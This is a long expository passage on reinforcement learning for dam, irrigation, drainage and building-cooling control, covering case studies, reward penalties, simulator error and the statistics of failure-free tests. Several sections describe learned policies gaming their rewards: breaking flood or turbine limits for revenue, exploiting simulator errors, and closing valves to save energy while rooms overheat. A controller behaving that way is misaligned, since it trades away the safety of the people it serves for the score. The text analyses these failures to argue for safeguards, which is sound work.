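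Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, compared their policy with much weaker baselines. Their suite of test problems includes DamEnv, a model of Lake Como in northern Italy with daily records from 1946 to 2010, of which 52 years are used for training and 13 for testing. They trained the policy with PPO, a common algorithm that changes the policy in small, limited steps. It beat four simple rules, which released a random amount, the middle of the possible range, the maximum, or an average of recent demand. They did not test it against a rule curve or the lake's own operators, although researchers can reconstruct from the records what those operators did. Osika and colleagues used the strongest baseline, an optimiser that worked in the same simulator as the learners, and theirs is the only one of these studies in which the learners lost.

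### Why researchers expect learning to help

Campo Carrera and Udias favour reinforcement learning mainly for its speed and the physical detail it can handle. They argue that hourly control of a plant with nonlinear efficiency curves and several water levels requires too much computation for dynamic programming, and that simpler mathematical programmes either take too long or leave out much of the physics. With a trained policy, most of the computation is done in advance, during training. They also consider the variety among their seven policies useful, because operators could pick one that suits the season or the state of the turbines.

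Fu, Lin and Xiong (2025) note in *MARLIN* that the computation for central planning grows with the cube of the number of reservoirs, so doubling the network means eight times the work. They also calculate that if each reservoir delivers its share with an independent error of 7 per cent, the accumulated error reaches 22 per cent after ten reservoirs. Their system gives each reservoir its own policy, which observes only neighbouring reservoirs and the local weather. In experiments on US river data, it responded to floods 68 per cent faster than the alternatives and needed 35 per cent less computation. These gains may not carry over to other networks, since three learners struggled with only four dams on the Nile.

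The best-tested argument for reinforcement learning concerns its use of forecasts. Model predictive control, the usual method, feeds the forecast into a model of the reservoir and recalculates the best plan at every step. In *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies*, Zanutto, Ficchì and colleagues (2025) object that this method passes forecast errors straight into the plan and handles only one objective. At Lake Como, they used an algorithm that selected which forecasts to use and how far ahead to look while it learned the release policy. The resulting policies had an 18 per cent larger hypervolume than policies without forecasts, and beat a two-step method that picks the forecasts first by 6 per cent. The algorithm tended to select accurate short-range forecasts over longer, potentially more informative ones.

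Zanutto and colleagues built their method on EMODPS, which they count as a form of reinforcement learning because it improves a policy by trial in a simulator. By that definition, the Nile study compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. The evidence for learning from forecasts at Como therefore supports EMODPS, which outperformed the neural-network learners on the Nile, but has little bearing on those learners.

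### A penalty is a price

Campo Carrera and Udias aimed to maximise revenue while strictly respecting the plant's safety limits. However, their reward subtracts a penalty from the revenue when the policy crosses a limit, so a learner that maximises the reward will cross a limit whenever the extra revenue exceeds the penalty.

Suppose that keeping a lake higher earns 1 extra unit a year and adds a 1-in-100 chance each year of a flood. If the designers price a flood at $F$ units, the higher lake is worth, on average,

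$$1 - 0.01F$$

units a year. At a price of 60 that comes to 0.4, so the policy keeps the lake high, and it would do the same at 99. Only a price above 100 makes it lower the lake. Nothing in the calculation forbids a flood. Over 30 years the higher lake brings a 26 per cent chance of at least one extra flood, and a policy that runs this risk at a price of 60 is doing exactly what its designers asked.

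The Baba policies did something similar with a less serious limit. The reward penalised frequent turbine starts, yet all seven policies started the turbines more often than the operators had, presumably because the extra revenue outweighed the penalty. At Soyang, the PPO policy earned the highest total reward of the three policies tested but broke its flood-control limit six times, while the other two broke it once each. Choosing by reward alone would have selected the policy with the most violations. Sseguya and Jun counted these violations, whereas Campo Carrera and Udias report average lake levels and peak spill for Baba but not the number of hours above the maximum level.

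Raising the penalty helps, but how much depends on its shape. If each centimetre above the limit earns 1 unit and the penalty for being $x$ centimetres over is $\rho x^2$, the net gain, $x - \rho x^2$, is greatest at $x = 1/(2\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.1$ the policy holds the lake 5 centimetres too high, and with $\rho = 10$ it still holds it half a millimetre too high. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on learning under constraints, states the general rule that a smooth penalty usually enforces a limit exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. A penalty of $\rho x$, which has a sharp corner at the limit, can enforce it exactly at a finite weight. In this example any $\rho$ above 1 is enough, though harder problems need further conditions. Very large weights also make training erratic and can leave the policy too cautious to be useful.

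DamEnv penalises overflow differently. It deducts 1 point for each day the lake is over the threshold, whether by a centimetre or a metre, multiplied by a weight that the user sets. Once the lake is over, this term gives the policy no reason to keep the flood small. If the user left every weight at 1, a day of overflow would be penalised as much as falling one cubic metre per second short of the day's demand. The one hard limit is in the simulator, which makes the dam release all it can above a set level, whatever the policy orders.

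In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) criticise the related deep-learning practice of adding the quantity one wants to limit to the objective with a fixed weight. Their smallest example can be read as a model of a lake. Let $x$ run from 0 for a low lake to $\pi/2$ for a full one, let the lost revenue be $\cos x$, and let the flood risk be $\sin x$. If an authority caps the risk at 0.5, the best permitted level is $x = \pi/6$. A learner that minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$ never chooses that level, whatever the weight $c$. It fills the lake if $c$ is below 1 and keeps it low if $c$ is above 1.

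They recommend putting the limit itself into the training problem, for example by letting the weight rise during training while the policy exceeds the limit and fall when there is room to spare. For a network that had to meet a target size, they reproduce a search in which finding a suitable fixed weight took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method needs one. They also object to fixed weights on grounds of accountability, because lowering a weight looks like routine tuning, while anyone can see when a stated limit is loosened.

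Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit genuine preferences, such as trading a little irrigation for a little more power. They also concede that a policy that respects a limit in training may break it on new data. Dams pose a further difficulty because every rule curve leaves some risk, so no operator can promise that a town will never flood. A usable limit therefore has to be more specific, such as the highest lake level allowed on a given date or the yearly probability of a flood. A separate safety layer can enforce the lake level at the gates, but operators need a simulator to estimate the probability.

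### Errors that pay

Suppose the simulator in the lake example puts the chance of a flood at 1 in 100 a year when it is really 1 in 50, and the designers set the penalty for a flood at 80 units. In the simulator, the higher lake gains 0.2 units a year on average, so the policy keeps it high, but at the real dam it loses 0.6 units a year. If the simulator had used the correct flood chance, a penalty of 80 would have been enough to prevent this.

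Training makes such mistakes more dangerous than they would be in an ordinary forecast. A learner tries millions of actions and keeps those that score best, and an action can score well because the simulator is wrong about it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this a precise definition. Let $J$ be a policy's expected total discounted reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

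$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) > J_{\text{sim}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{real}}(\pi') > J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

In words, the simulator and reality rank the two policies in opposite orders. The main theorem covers any set of policies that leaves room for small adjustments in every direction. Unless all policies score the same, a simulator either ranks the whole set exactly as reality does or reverses at least one pair. This holds even if the set contains only policies close to the best.

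A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also has a bound on its size. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the simulator's largest error in the probability of any outcome, taken over every state and action. Then no two policies can be reversed by more than about

$$\frac{\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is $100\delta$, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it is $10{,}000\delta$. The Bansagar study used 0.999, which gives $1{,}000{,}000\delta$. Total reward can't exceed 1,000 at that setting, so the simulator's probabilities would have to be right to within 1 in 100,000 to rule out a reversal worth 1 per cent of that maximum. Actual reversals may be far smaller than this bound, and the proofs cover only problems with a finite number of states and actions. But a dam needs a low discount rate so that next season's shortage counts today, and a low rate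 also makes the policy more sensitive to errors. The error $\delta$ is measured in the worst state, which could well be a full lake in a record flood, where the simulator has the least data.

The evidence that the Baba simulator is accurate comes from feeding it the operators' own decisions, but the learned policies behaved differently. M06 sent 62 per cent more water through the gated spillway than the operators had, and M05 started the turbines three times as often, so both took the neural network into conditions for which it had fewer examples. Campo Carrera and Udias did rule out the possibility that the policies benefited from water that did not exist, because inflows and outflows balanced to within 0.016 per cent of the historical figure.

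The energy gain is harder to check. M03 transferred 4.5 per cent more water than the operators and generated 10.2 per cent more electricity at Baba. Part of the difference must come from water that it sent through the turbines instead of the gate. The rest depends on how much energy the network predicts from each cubic metre, which only an independent model or a trial at the plant could confirm. The network also explained 99 per cent of the variation in energy but 93 per cent of the variation in the water level at the powerhouse dam, so it predicted revenue better than a level on which safety may depend. To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, Campo Carrera and Udias suggest that a policy could keep learning online, but that would bring back the problem of trial and error on a live dam.

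### Whose losses count

A single reward adds up effects on different people, so the total doesn't show how those effects are distributed. With equal weights, an irrigation shortfall of 10 units in Egypt and none in Sudan scores the same as 5 units in each country. The reward favors neither outcome, so chance details of the simulator may determine how the shortfall is divided.

Unequal weights settle the matter, but someone has to choose them. In MARLIN, Fu and colleagues give each reservoir its own flood weight, based on the priority of protecting populated areas. If a city's reservoir has a weight of 10 and a rural one a weight of 1, the policy will leave the rural reservoir above its safe level for nine days to spare the city's reservoir one day above its own. Officials might make the same choice in an emergency, and might be right. With a learned policy, though, someone makes that choice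 before training by setting the weights, and the people beside the rural reservoir may never hear of it. Xiang and colleagues let their weights change with conditions, which improved the Three Gorges policy but also makes it harder to tell afterwards which loss the policy accepted to avoid another on a given day.

A weighted sum can also miss a compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose one policy gives Ethiopia 10 units of benefit and Egypt none, another gives Egypt 10 and Ethiopia none, and a third gives each country 4. With equal weights the totals are 10, 10 and 8. Shifting weight towards either country raises the score of the policy that favours it, so the compromise never wins. Alternating between the two extremes would give each country 5 on average, more than the compromise does, but Egyptian farmers would get nothing in some years.

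Keeping the four scores separate, as Osika and colleagues did, lets governments see and discuss such compromises, but it doesn't settle which scores to include. Baba's reward, for example, counts all the water that crosses to Daule-Peripa as income and penalises large spills, but it gives no credit for leaving a moderate flow in the Quevedo, the river that Baba takes its water from. On the Nile, Osika and colleagues mention that Ethiopia's dam could help Sudan by regulating floods, though none of their four objectives measures flooding, so a policy from their model would protect Sudanese towns from high water only incidentally.

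## Forty studies of learned water control: where the policies were tested

The learned policies for Baba and the Nile have run only in computer models, as have most policies for other water systems. Kåge and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field systematically in *Reinforcement learning applications in water resource management*. On 7 May 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of academic papers, for work from 2013 onwards that applied reinforcement learning to water. The search returned 678 records. Removing duplicates and reading titles and abstracts left 159, of which they kept 40. Papers had to be in English, be peer-reviewed, and explain their states, actions and rewards. They excluded some papers for not defining these.

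| Field | Studies | Most common way of training |
|---|---|---|
| Urban drainage and stormwater | 10 | Simulator |
| Irrigation | 9 | Simulator |
| Drinking-water networks | 7 | Simulator |
| Hydropower | 6 | Stored operating records |
| Canals, wastewater and others | 8 | Simulator |

Besides categories for simulators and stored records, Kåge and colleagues had a mixed category. It includes both policies that went from a simulator to real equipment and policies that went from records to a simulator, and they do not count real trials separately.

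At least one of the 40 studies led to a real trial, on six almond trees in California. Ding and Du (2024) describe it in *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field*, a longer version of the paper that the review covers. They estimate that learning in a real orchard would take about 384 years, because the controller makes only one decision a day. They therefore built a simulator of soil water, adjusted it to two months of measurements from the six trees, and trained the policy in it on ten years of weather. The policy then watered the trees for 15 days. It used 9.52 per cent less water than a standard method, which replaces the moisture that the weather has removed since the last watering, without harming the trees.

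Before each watering, a model predicted the resulting soil moisture, and if the prediction was too wet or too dry, the system fell back on the standard method's amount. The model came from the simulator in which the policy had trained, so the same error could mislead both the policy and the check. The fifteen-day test also gives little evidence of how the system would perform over a whole dry summer. But a failure would have killed a few trees at most, and no trial on a large dam would carry so little risk.

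Kåge and colleagues conclude that the field's main gap is between simulation and real use. To narrow it, several of the studies added random disturbances to the simulated states, but nobody had thoroughly analysed how well this works. The most common way to enforce a limit, such as a maximum water level, was a penalty in the reward, which has the weaknesses seen in the Baba and Soyang results. Researchers mostly designed these rewards by trial and error, and many did not explain how they chose their algorithms' settings. Kåge and colleagues recommend more work on offline learning and on explaining a policy's decisions, and an open hydropower simulator.

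Later work has not changed this picture much. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for sewers and treatment plants together, again in a simulator (*Pollution-based integrated real-time control for urban drainage systems*). *Closing the Gap to the Oracle* (Schuetze, Kunze and Grové, 2026), an irrigation benchmark, describes existing learned schedulers as often unstable and unable to enforce physical limits. Outside water control, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2026) compared four learned controllers with a classical one on machines such as aerial robots, starting from the premise that it is still unclear when learned controllers are a suitable alternative.

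Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, note that researchers seldom report real-world results, and count a river-flow controller among the systems that exist only in simulation. To measure the gap between simulation and reality safely, they had a policy play video games on a separate computer, which it watched through a camera and controlled through an emulated keyboard. They put the drop in performance when a policy trained in simulation moved to the real rig at 1,160 per cent of human level. The games were presumably the same in both settings, so the camera, the keyboard and the timing must account for most of the loss. A policy that learned directly on the rig reached about 49 per cent of human level after 10 million steps. At Baba, where the policy acts once an hour, that many steps would take more than 1,100 years.

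### Policies in unfamiliar conditions

The clearest failure among the 40 studies came from irrigation. Kelly, Foster and Schultz (2024) trained a policy to maximise crop profit and tested it on new seasons created with a weather model. Kåge and colleagues report that the policy did well in states that had appeared in training but worse than the baseline in new ones, which suggests that it overfitted its training seasons.

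A policy trained in a simulator can come to depend on the quirks of the seasons it was trained on, even though the simulator can supply any number of seasons. Kåge and colleagues therefore recommend separate validation and test data for these policies too, as is normal elsewhere in machine learning. In *Deep reinforcement learning for irrigation scheduling using high-dimensional sensor feedback*, for instance, Saikai, Peake and Chenu (2023) trained an irrigation policy for wheat on the weather of 1981 to 2010 and tested it separately.

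A policy may do badly under new conditions because the task is impossible. Bertoni, Giuliani and Castelletti (2017), also among the 40, trained a reservoir policy with the record-based method of Ernst and colleagues and then changed the statistics of the inflow. The policy met the demand for water when inflows were normal or high but not when they were low. They attributed the failure to the small inflows and the lack of storage. If they were right, no policy could have met the demand in full. To tell a poor policy from an impossible task, a tester needs to know the best achievable result, for example from an optimiser given all the inflows in advance.

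Koo (2025), in *Model predictive approaches for real-time reservoir flood control under uncertainty*, found a similar dependence on training conditions in a neural network trained to copy an optimiser. The study used Daecheong Reservoir in South Korea, where heavy rains in quick succession caused severe floods below several dams in 2020. The optimiser took about ten minutes to plan releases, too long in a fast-rising flood, while the network took less than a second. The network was reliable in conditions like those it had trained on. A second design was reliable across a wider range of conditions. It used a network only to set the weights of a simpler optimiser, which recalculated the releases at every step.

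### When the forecast is wrong

Kåge and colleagues also describe a wastewater study in which learned controllers broke water-level limits, partly because the inflow forecasts were wrong, but the original paper reports nearly the opposite. Seo, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Smart Joint Control Scheme for On/Off Pumping Systems*, used a year of records from a treatment plant in Busan, South Korea, training on 270 days and testing on 57. The water in the plant's pumping station has to stay between a minimum and a maximum level. A neural network forecast the inflow, and each controller decided whether to run one, two or three pumps.

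An ordinary optimiser that fixed its schedule for the whole day broke the limits badly, because forecast errors accumulated from hour to hour. Model predictive control, which replans constantly, broke them much less often, but still more often than the two learned policies, which kept within the limits at least as well as the plant's own staff. Compared with the staff, the better learned policy cut the electricity bill by 3.94 per cent, model predictive control by 3.86 per cent, and an optimiser that knew every future inflow by 4.66 per cent.

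Seo and colleagues explain that model predictive control treated the forecast as exact and tended to react only after the level had crossed a limit. The learned policies were trained with imperfect forecasts, and a violation was penalized and ended the training run, so they learned to stay away from the limits. A predictive controller with a safety margin might have closed much of the performance gap. The test days were in spring, outside Busan's summer rains, so the study provides little evidence about how the policies would handle an extreme inflow.

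The same experiment showed that a controller's behavior depends heavily on its reward. An earlier learned controller whose reward ignored pump wear switched the pumps 10,960 times in the 57 days, about twice the allowed number.

Other drainage studies also found that learned controllers tolerate errors. According to Kåge and colleagues, Saliba and colleagues (2020) added noise to the rainfall forecasts and water levels that a stormwater controller received, and it still managed the flooding. Huang, Wang and Dong report in *Dimensions of superiority* that learned control of urban drainage was robust and adaptable. This is good evidence about random errors, which partly cancel out over a day. The sensors at Taum Sauk were wrong in the same direction every hour, which a test with random noise would not reproduce.

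Kåge and colleagues also report that Tian and colleagues (2024) made small changes to the inputs of two drainage controllers. The one trained with PPO reacted more strongly than the one trained with a deep Q-network, the neural-network form of Q-learning. A drainage controller has to respond to changes in rainfall, so sensitivity is not a failure in itself. But testing for it shows which gauges a policy depends on most, and so where a faulty reading would do the most harm.

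Readings can also arrive late or not at all. *Physics-guided Emulators Reveal Resilience and Fragility under Operational Latencies and Outages* (2025) tests river-forecasting models under those conditions and concludes that accuracy on complete, up-to-date data does not show that a model is ready for operation. A policy that acts on such forecasts would need testing under the same conditions.

### What thirty years without a failure can show

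Even a perfect simulator would leave a problem of numbers. Suppose a policy replays thirty years of recorded inflows and never floods the town. If the chance of a flood is $p$ each year, independently of other years, the probability of $n$ years without one is $(1-p)^n$. To turn a clean run into an upper limit on $p$, statisticians ask how high $p$ could be before the run would count as a 1-in-20 stroke of luck:

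$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

At 95 per cent confidence, a thirty-year run without a failure rules out only failure rates above 9.5 per cent a year. A policy that floods the town once every eleven years on average could still produce such a run.

A policy that fails in every 1-in-100-year flood would probably also pass, because the probability that a thirty-year record contains no such flood is $0.99^{30}$, or 0.74. The table gives both figures for other test lengths.

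| Years without a failure | Highest yearly failure rate still plausible | Chance that the test contains no 1-in-100-year flood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (as in the Baba test) | 25.9% | 0.90 |
| 13 (as in the Lake Como test) | 20.6% | 0.88 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.74 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.05 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | practically 0 |

Showing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 a year therefore takes about 30,000 years without a failure, or about 47,000 years if one failure occurs. No river could provide a record that long under one climate, because the world was in an ice age 30,000 years ago.

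Pooling many dams' records to get round this assumes that failures are independent and that the controller stays the same. The Corps of Engineers' 700 or more dams together add up 30,000 years of operation in about 43 years, but neighbouring dams meet the same storms, and if they all ran the same software, one flaw could show up at many of them in the same week. Taum Sauk's decades of operation were not evidence that the plant was safe after its owner raised the water and changed the sensors. A learned policy changes every time someone retrains it, so its count of failure-free years should restart from zero each time.

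Taking measurements more often does not add flood seasons to a record. *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) fits a model of inflows to dams on the lower Columbia River in the United States, using 70,080 hourly readings at each site. That is plenty for describing ordinary conditions, but the readings cover only eight years and therefore eight flood seasons.

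Engineers can get more out of a short record by fitting a curve to each year's highest lake level and extending it to levels that nobody has seen. This works tolerably when the system behaves smoothly, as water flowing over a fixed lip does. But a neural network may behave very differently just beyond its training data, and a curve fitted to its behaviour in ordinary floods would not show this.

### Synthetic inflows

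The usual partial remedy for a short inflow record is to fit a statistical model to it and draw as many artificial years as the test requires. *InFlow* (2026) tests policies for a seasonal energy store this way, though the policies came from conventional optimisation, not reinforcement learning. Each policy went through 3,000 simulated runs of four years. Dropping the first year of each run left 9,000 years to score, enough to put an upper limit of about 1 in 3,000 a year on the probability of a failure that never appeared in the test.

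That limit holds only in the model's artificial world. More draws reduce sampling error but don't correct errors in the model. Suppose a river's record suggests a 10-year flood of 1,000 cubic metres per second and a 100-year flood of 1,500. One modeller assumes that each tenfold step in rarity adds another 500, and another assumes that each step multiplies the flow by 1.5. Both fit the record, but they give the 10,000-year flood as 2,500 and 3,375. If the dam can pass 3,000, it will be overwhelmed once in 100,000 years on the first assumption and about once in 5,000 on the second. Thirty years of data can hardly show which assumption is right, and a million synthetic years generated from either one would only reproduce it.

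Some published simulators make a much stronger assumption about rainfall. In the reservoir problem of *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration*, the rain at each step is the absolute value of a draw from a bell curve. If a step is a day, a day with 50% more rain than the 100-year day would occur less than once in eight million years. Extreme days are far more common in real rainfall than a bell curve predicts. The simplification is harmless for comparing algorithms, but a policy's training in this simulator would include practically no record storms.

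The Columbia model's 95 per cent range contained the real inflow in 92 to 95 per cent of cases. That is a good fit, though at the worst site surprises were up to 60 per cent more frequent than the model implies, and the check does not cover the rarest ones. At the three downstream dams, the uncertainty grew with the release from the dam above. An inflow generator that does not account for the operators' decisions would miss this, and so would a policy trained on it.

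The timing of storms matters as well as their size, because two moderate storms a few days apart can be worse for a full lake than one large one. Koo writes that traditional methods of generating synthetic inflows struggle to reproduce how one day's inflow depends on the days before. A neural network that also estimates its own uncertainty did better, but was highly accurate only over short horizons. Large sets of synthetic inflows slow down optimisers that must consider them all, so Koo compared ways of reducing the sets. One method best preserved the overall statistics, but two others best preserved the extremes, which matter most for flood control.

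A tester can instead add extremes on purpose. The drinking-water problem in the suite by Salaorni and colleagues has 31 files of artificial demand for training, of which five are stressful and five extreme. These give the policy practice in conditions that a short record might never contain. But because the designers chose how often the extremes occur, the test results don't give a yearly failure rate. *Upstream reservoir operation and downstream floodplain risk*, a July 2026 review by Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, cites a conventional optimiser that met all storage and flood limits in 93 per cent of its simulated scenarios, against 60 to 70 per cent for fixed rules. This is a fair comparison of the two methods, but whether failure in the other 7 per cent is alarming depends on how likely those scenarios are on the real river, which the percentage doesn't show.

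### A changing climate

All of these calculations assume that the future will be statistically like the past. If warming turns a river's 100-year flood into a 50-year one, the chance of at least one flood that size in the next thirty years rises from 26 to 45 per cent. The oldest years of a long record then reduce the error due to chance but describe conditions that no longer hold.

Tran and colleagues use this to argue that rule curves are becoming inadequate because engineers built them on past records. They count reinforcement learning among the adaptive methods that could do better. A policy that responds to current conditions may well cope with a shift that a fixed calendar cannot handle. But it learned how to respond from the same past records, or from a simulator fitted to them, so the objection applies to it too.

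Modellers can at least test a policy against a stated change. *InFlow* repeats its test with average dry-season inflow 40 per cent lower. Policies that allowed for an error in the inflow model cost slightly more on average in the expected climate, but their worst years were much milder. In the drier climate they no longer cost more, and their worst years were still milder. Modellers can therefore protect a policy somewhat against a wrong model, provided that they guess the direction of the error correctly. Nobody yet knows whether a 40 per cent drop is too large or too small an assumption for a given river in 2060.

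Floods also depend on more than inflow. Tran and colleagues consider the rivers around Ho Chi Minh City, where a high river, heavy local rain and a high tide can coincide and raise the water further than any one would alone. Reservoir studies usually represent the river downstream with a fixed curve that converts flow into water level. A policy trained with such a curve would release water as readily at high tide as at low tide, however many synthetic years of inflow were used in training.

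## Learned controllers on real equipment: cooling plant and drinking water

A few learned controllers run real equipment, mostly cooling systems for large buildings and data centres. One sets chemical doses at the drinking-water works in Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 people in Alberta, Canada. In each case, engineers put fixed limits around the learned policy and kept the older control method ready to take over. Dam operators could copy some of these safeguards, but others work only because a building warms up slowly and can be cooled again.

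### Google's data centres

Pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry away the heat that servers give off. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built a program that recommended settings for this equipment, and staff carried out the recommendations by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators found this took too much effort. The next version therefore adjusted the equipment directly.

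Every five minutes, the program controlling a data centre's cooling sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The program discarded combinations that broke the operators' limits or whose effects it could not predict confidently, then chose the one predicted to use the least energy. The data centre's own control system checked that choice against a second set of limits before applying it.

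Other software checked whether the program had broken any limits. If it had, the plant switched gradually to a neutral state to avoid sudden changes. The cloud program and the site communicated constantly. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the conventional rules on site then took over. Google also restricted the program to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, which gave up some of the possible savings.

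The data centres used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling when the program launched, and around 30 per cent less about nine months later. Both figures are relative to the same data centres before AI control, so other changes at the sites could account for part of the gain. Gamble and Gao do not report how many times limits were broken or operators took over.

### Two buildings, on alternate days

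DeepMind and Google then worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems, to run a similar algorithm in two commercial facilities, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a much better comparison than the data-centre one. For three months at each site, the team alternated daily between the learned controller and the plant's existing rules. They excluded the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller's decisions could still affect the results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand.

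The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy than the old rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Engineers had tuned those rules beforehand, so the savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. The controller saved least in hot weather with high demand, when the machines ran close to capacity and it had few options. A reservoir controller has similarly few options during a large flood.

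*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as reinforcement learning, but as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres unless a public primary source shows that they used more than predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues call their core algorithm similar to the one in the data centres, and theirs looks only 15 minutes ahead, so the distinction between reinforcement learning and predictive control is slight in both cases. The important facts for safety are that the controller learned from its own results and sometimes experimented on a working plant.

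### How the controller chose a setting

Every five minutes the controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as the temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps to run. It had to respect 59 limits on the settings and 24 on later sensor readings. The limits on settings were easy to enforce because software can refuse to send a forbidden command. But the controller had to predict whether a command would push a water temperature over its limit, because that also depends on the weather and the building.

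It generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, then predicted the energy use and the limited sensor readings for each one. Let $\mu(a)$ be the average of the ten predictions of a reading after action $a$, and $\sigma(a)$ their spread, measured as a standard deviation. With an upper limit $u$ on that reading, the controller kept the action only if

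$$\mu(a) + \sigma(a) \le u$$

Suppose the limit is 45°F. An action with an average prediction of 44.5 and a spread of 0.3 passes, because the two add up to 44.8. An action with a lower average of 44.2 but a spread of 1.0 fails, at 45.2, because the networks disagree too much about it. From the actions that passed, the controller picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding the spread as a penalty. On 5 per cent of steps, about 14 a day, it favoured uncertain actions that had passed the filter, to learn from them.

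Luo and colleagues chose this filter over a penalty because they found it very hard to get specific penalty values for broken limits. It avoids the trade-off in the Baba policies, which started the turbines more often to earn extra revenue. But it catches errors only when the networks disagree, and ten networks trained on the same faulty readings can all be wrong in the same way.

The trial produced an example, although Luo and colleagues present it as a success. The controller was letting the shared supply water warm toward its 45°F limit. One chiller's own sensor read 2 degrees higher than the sensor on the shared pipe, and the controller learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to 45°F. That setting was correct if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one. If the pipe sensor read 2 degrees low, the water was at 47°F and the plant was over its limit while the sensor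 showed 45°F. The program at Taum Sauk relied on its displaced sensors in the same way, though in an office people would notice that the rooms were warm.

The controller stayed within the 24 sensor limits most of the time, about as reliably as the old rule-based controller. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team worked with Trane to fix these. Facility managers had never had to specify their limits so exactly, and some combinations of limits left no permitted setting.

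When that happened, the controller handed the plant back to the old rules. It also lost control automatically if it broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. Either the AI team or Trane could switch it off by hand if they disliked its recommendations. After any of these handovers, Trane's staff had to flip a switch to turn it back on. The building's system also ran safety checks and could change a command before it reached the machines.

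The team retrained the networks daily, so each version ran for at most a day. The three months of results are therefore evidence about the retraining procedure and the fixed safeguards around it, more than about any one policy.

### What the old records leave out

Before the trial, Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from the old rules, which always chose the same settings in the same conditions. Networks trained on these records predicted energy use well while ignoring the settings, because weather and demand explained nearly all the variation in it. A controller that relied on such a network had no basis for choosing good settings over bad ones, and an ordinary accuracy test did not reveal the problem.

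The team therefore wrote a few dozen checks from engineering knowledge, such as that running two chillers when demand is low should use more energy than running one. The average score on these checks became the main test for releasing a new version. The team also cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50, and trained only on data from the days when the learned controller was in charge, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much. They gave up on learning how many chillers to run and wrote a rule instead, because a chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once in two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

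Data centre logs also lack diversity, according to *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), because routine rules and safety limits keep the plant in a few familiar conditions. The paper proposes building physical laws into the model to constrain it in conditions the logs don't cover. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training an airflow policy on sensor records and simulated conditions that have not yet occurred. Meta ruled out training on the live plant because a partly trained policy could breach service requirements or let equipment get dangerously hot.

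The best recent live result nevertheless comes from offline reinforcement learning. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 14 to 21 per cent less cooling energy and no violation of any safety or operating limit, over a total of 2,000 hours of short and long experiments in a working data centre. So routine records can be enough with a suitable method, at least at that site. But by the calculation used for thirty flood-free years, 2,000 hours without a violation rule out only rates above about one in 670 hours, or 13 a year. Briefly exceeding a temperature limit 13 times a year may be tolerable in a data centre, depending on the limit.

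There are still few live results of this kind. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

### A hotel that only listens

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cautious trial of a controller that decides every five minutes how far to open the chilled-water valves on 104 cooling units in a hotel. So far the controller has run only in shadow mode, meaning it logs what it would have done while the existing controller moves the valves.

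The team's first version learned in a simulator built from the hotel's records. For each situation, the simulator looked up similar past moments and replayed what had followed. The old controller opened valves when rooms were hot, so the records were full of hot rooms with open valves. For some units, the simulator reproduced that pattern as cause and effect, so a policy trained in it could learn that opening a cooling valve heats the room. For most of the room-level units, the simulated valve had no effect. The team abandoned the simulator, and the second version learns every night directly from the recorded steps, with a penalty for straying far from the policy already in place.

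They also found that a controller rewarded for using less energy than its target can score well by closing the valve and leaving the guests too hot. They now penalise only energy use above the target.

None of the safeguards are learned. A valve can move by at most 10 percentage points per cycle, so going from closed to fully open takes at least 50 minutes. The software holds each setting for a minimum time and sends commands only to units with the status "live". A unit under active control returns to shadow mode when its measured rate of violations reaches 60 per cent. That threshold may be acceptable when a violation means only that a room is a degree too warm. The limit on valve speed suits a hotel, but the same limit on spillway gates could cause a disaster at a dam where the lake is rising fast.

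Ali and colleagues claim no savings yet. The log records how far the program's advice differs from what the existing controller did, but not how warm the rooms would have been if the valves had followed the advice. After replaying sixty days of data, the team judged the program fit to take over, but they state that only a trial in which it controls the equipment can show whether it does better.

### Drayton Valley: prediction

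Drayton Valley takes its water from a river. Its plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together, and then draws the water through membrane filters. Several times a day it backwashes the filters, pushing water backwards through them to clean them.

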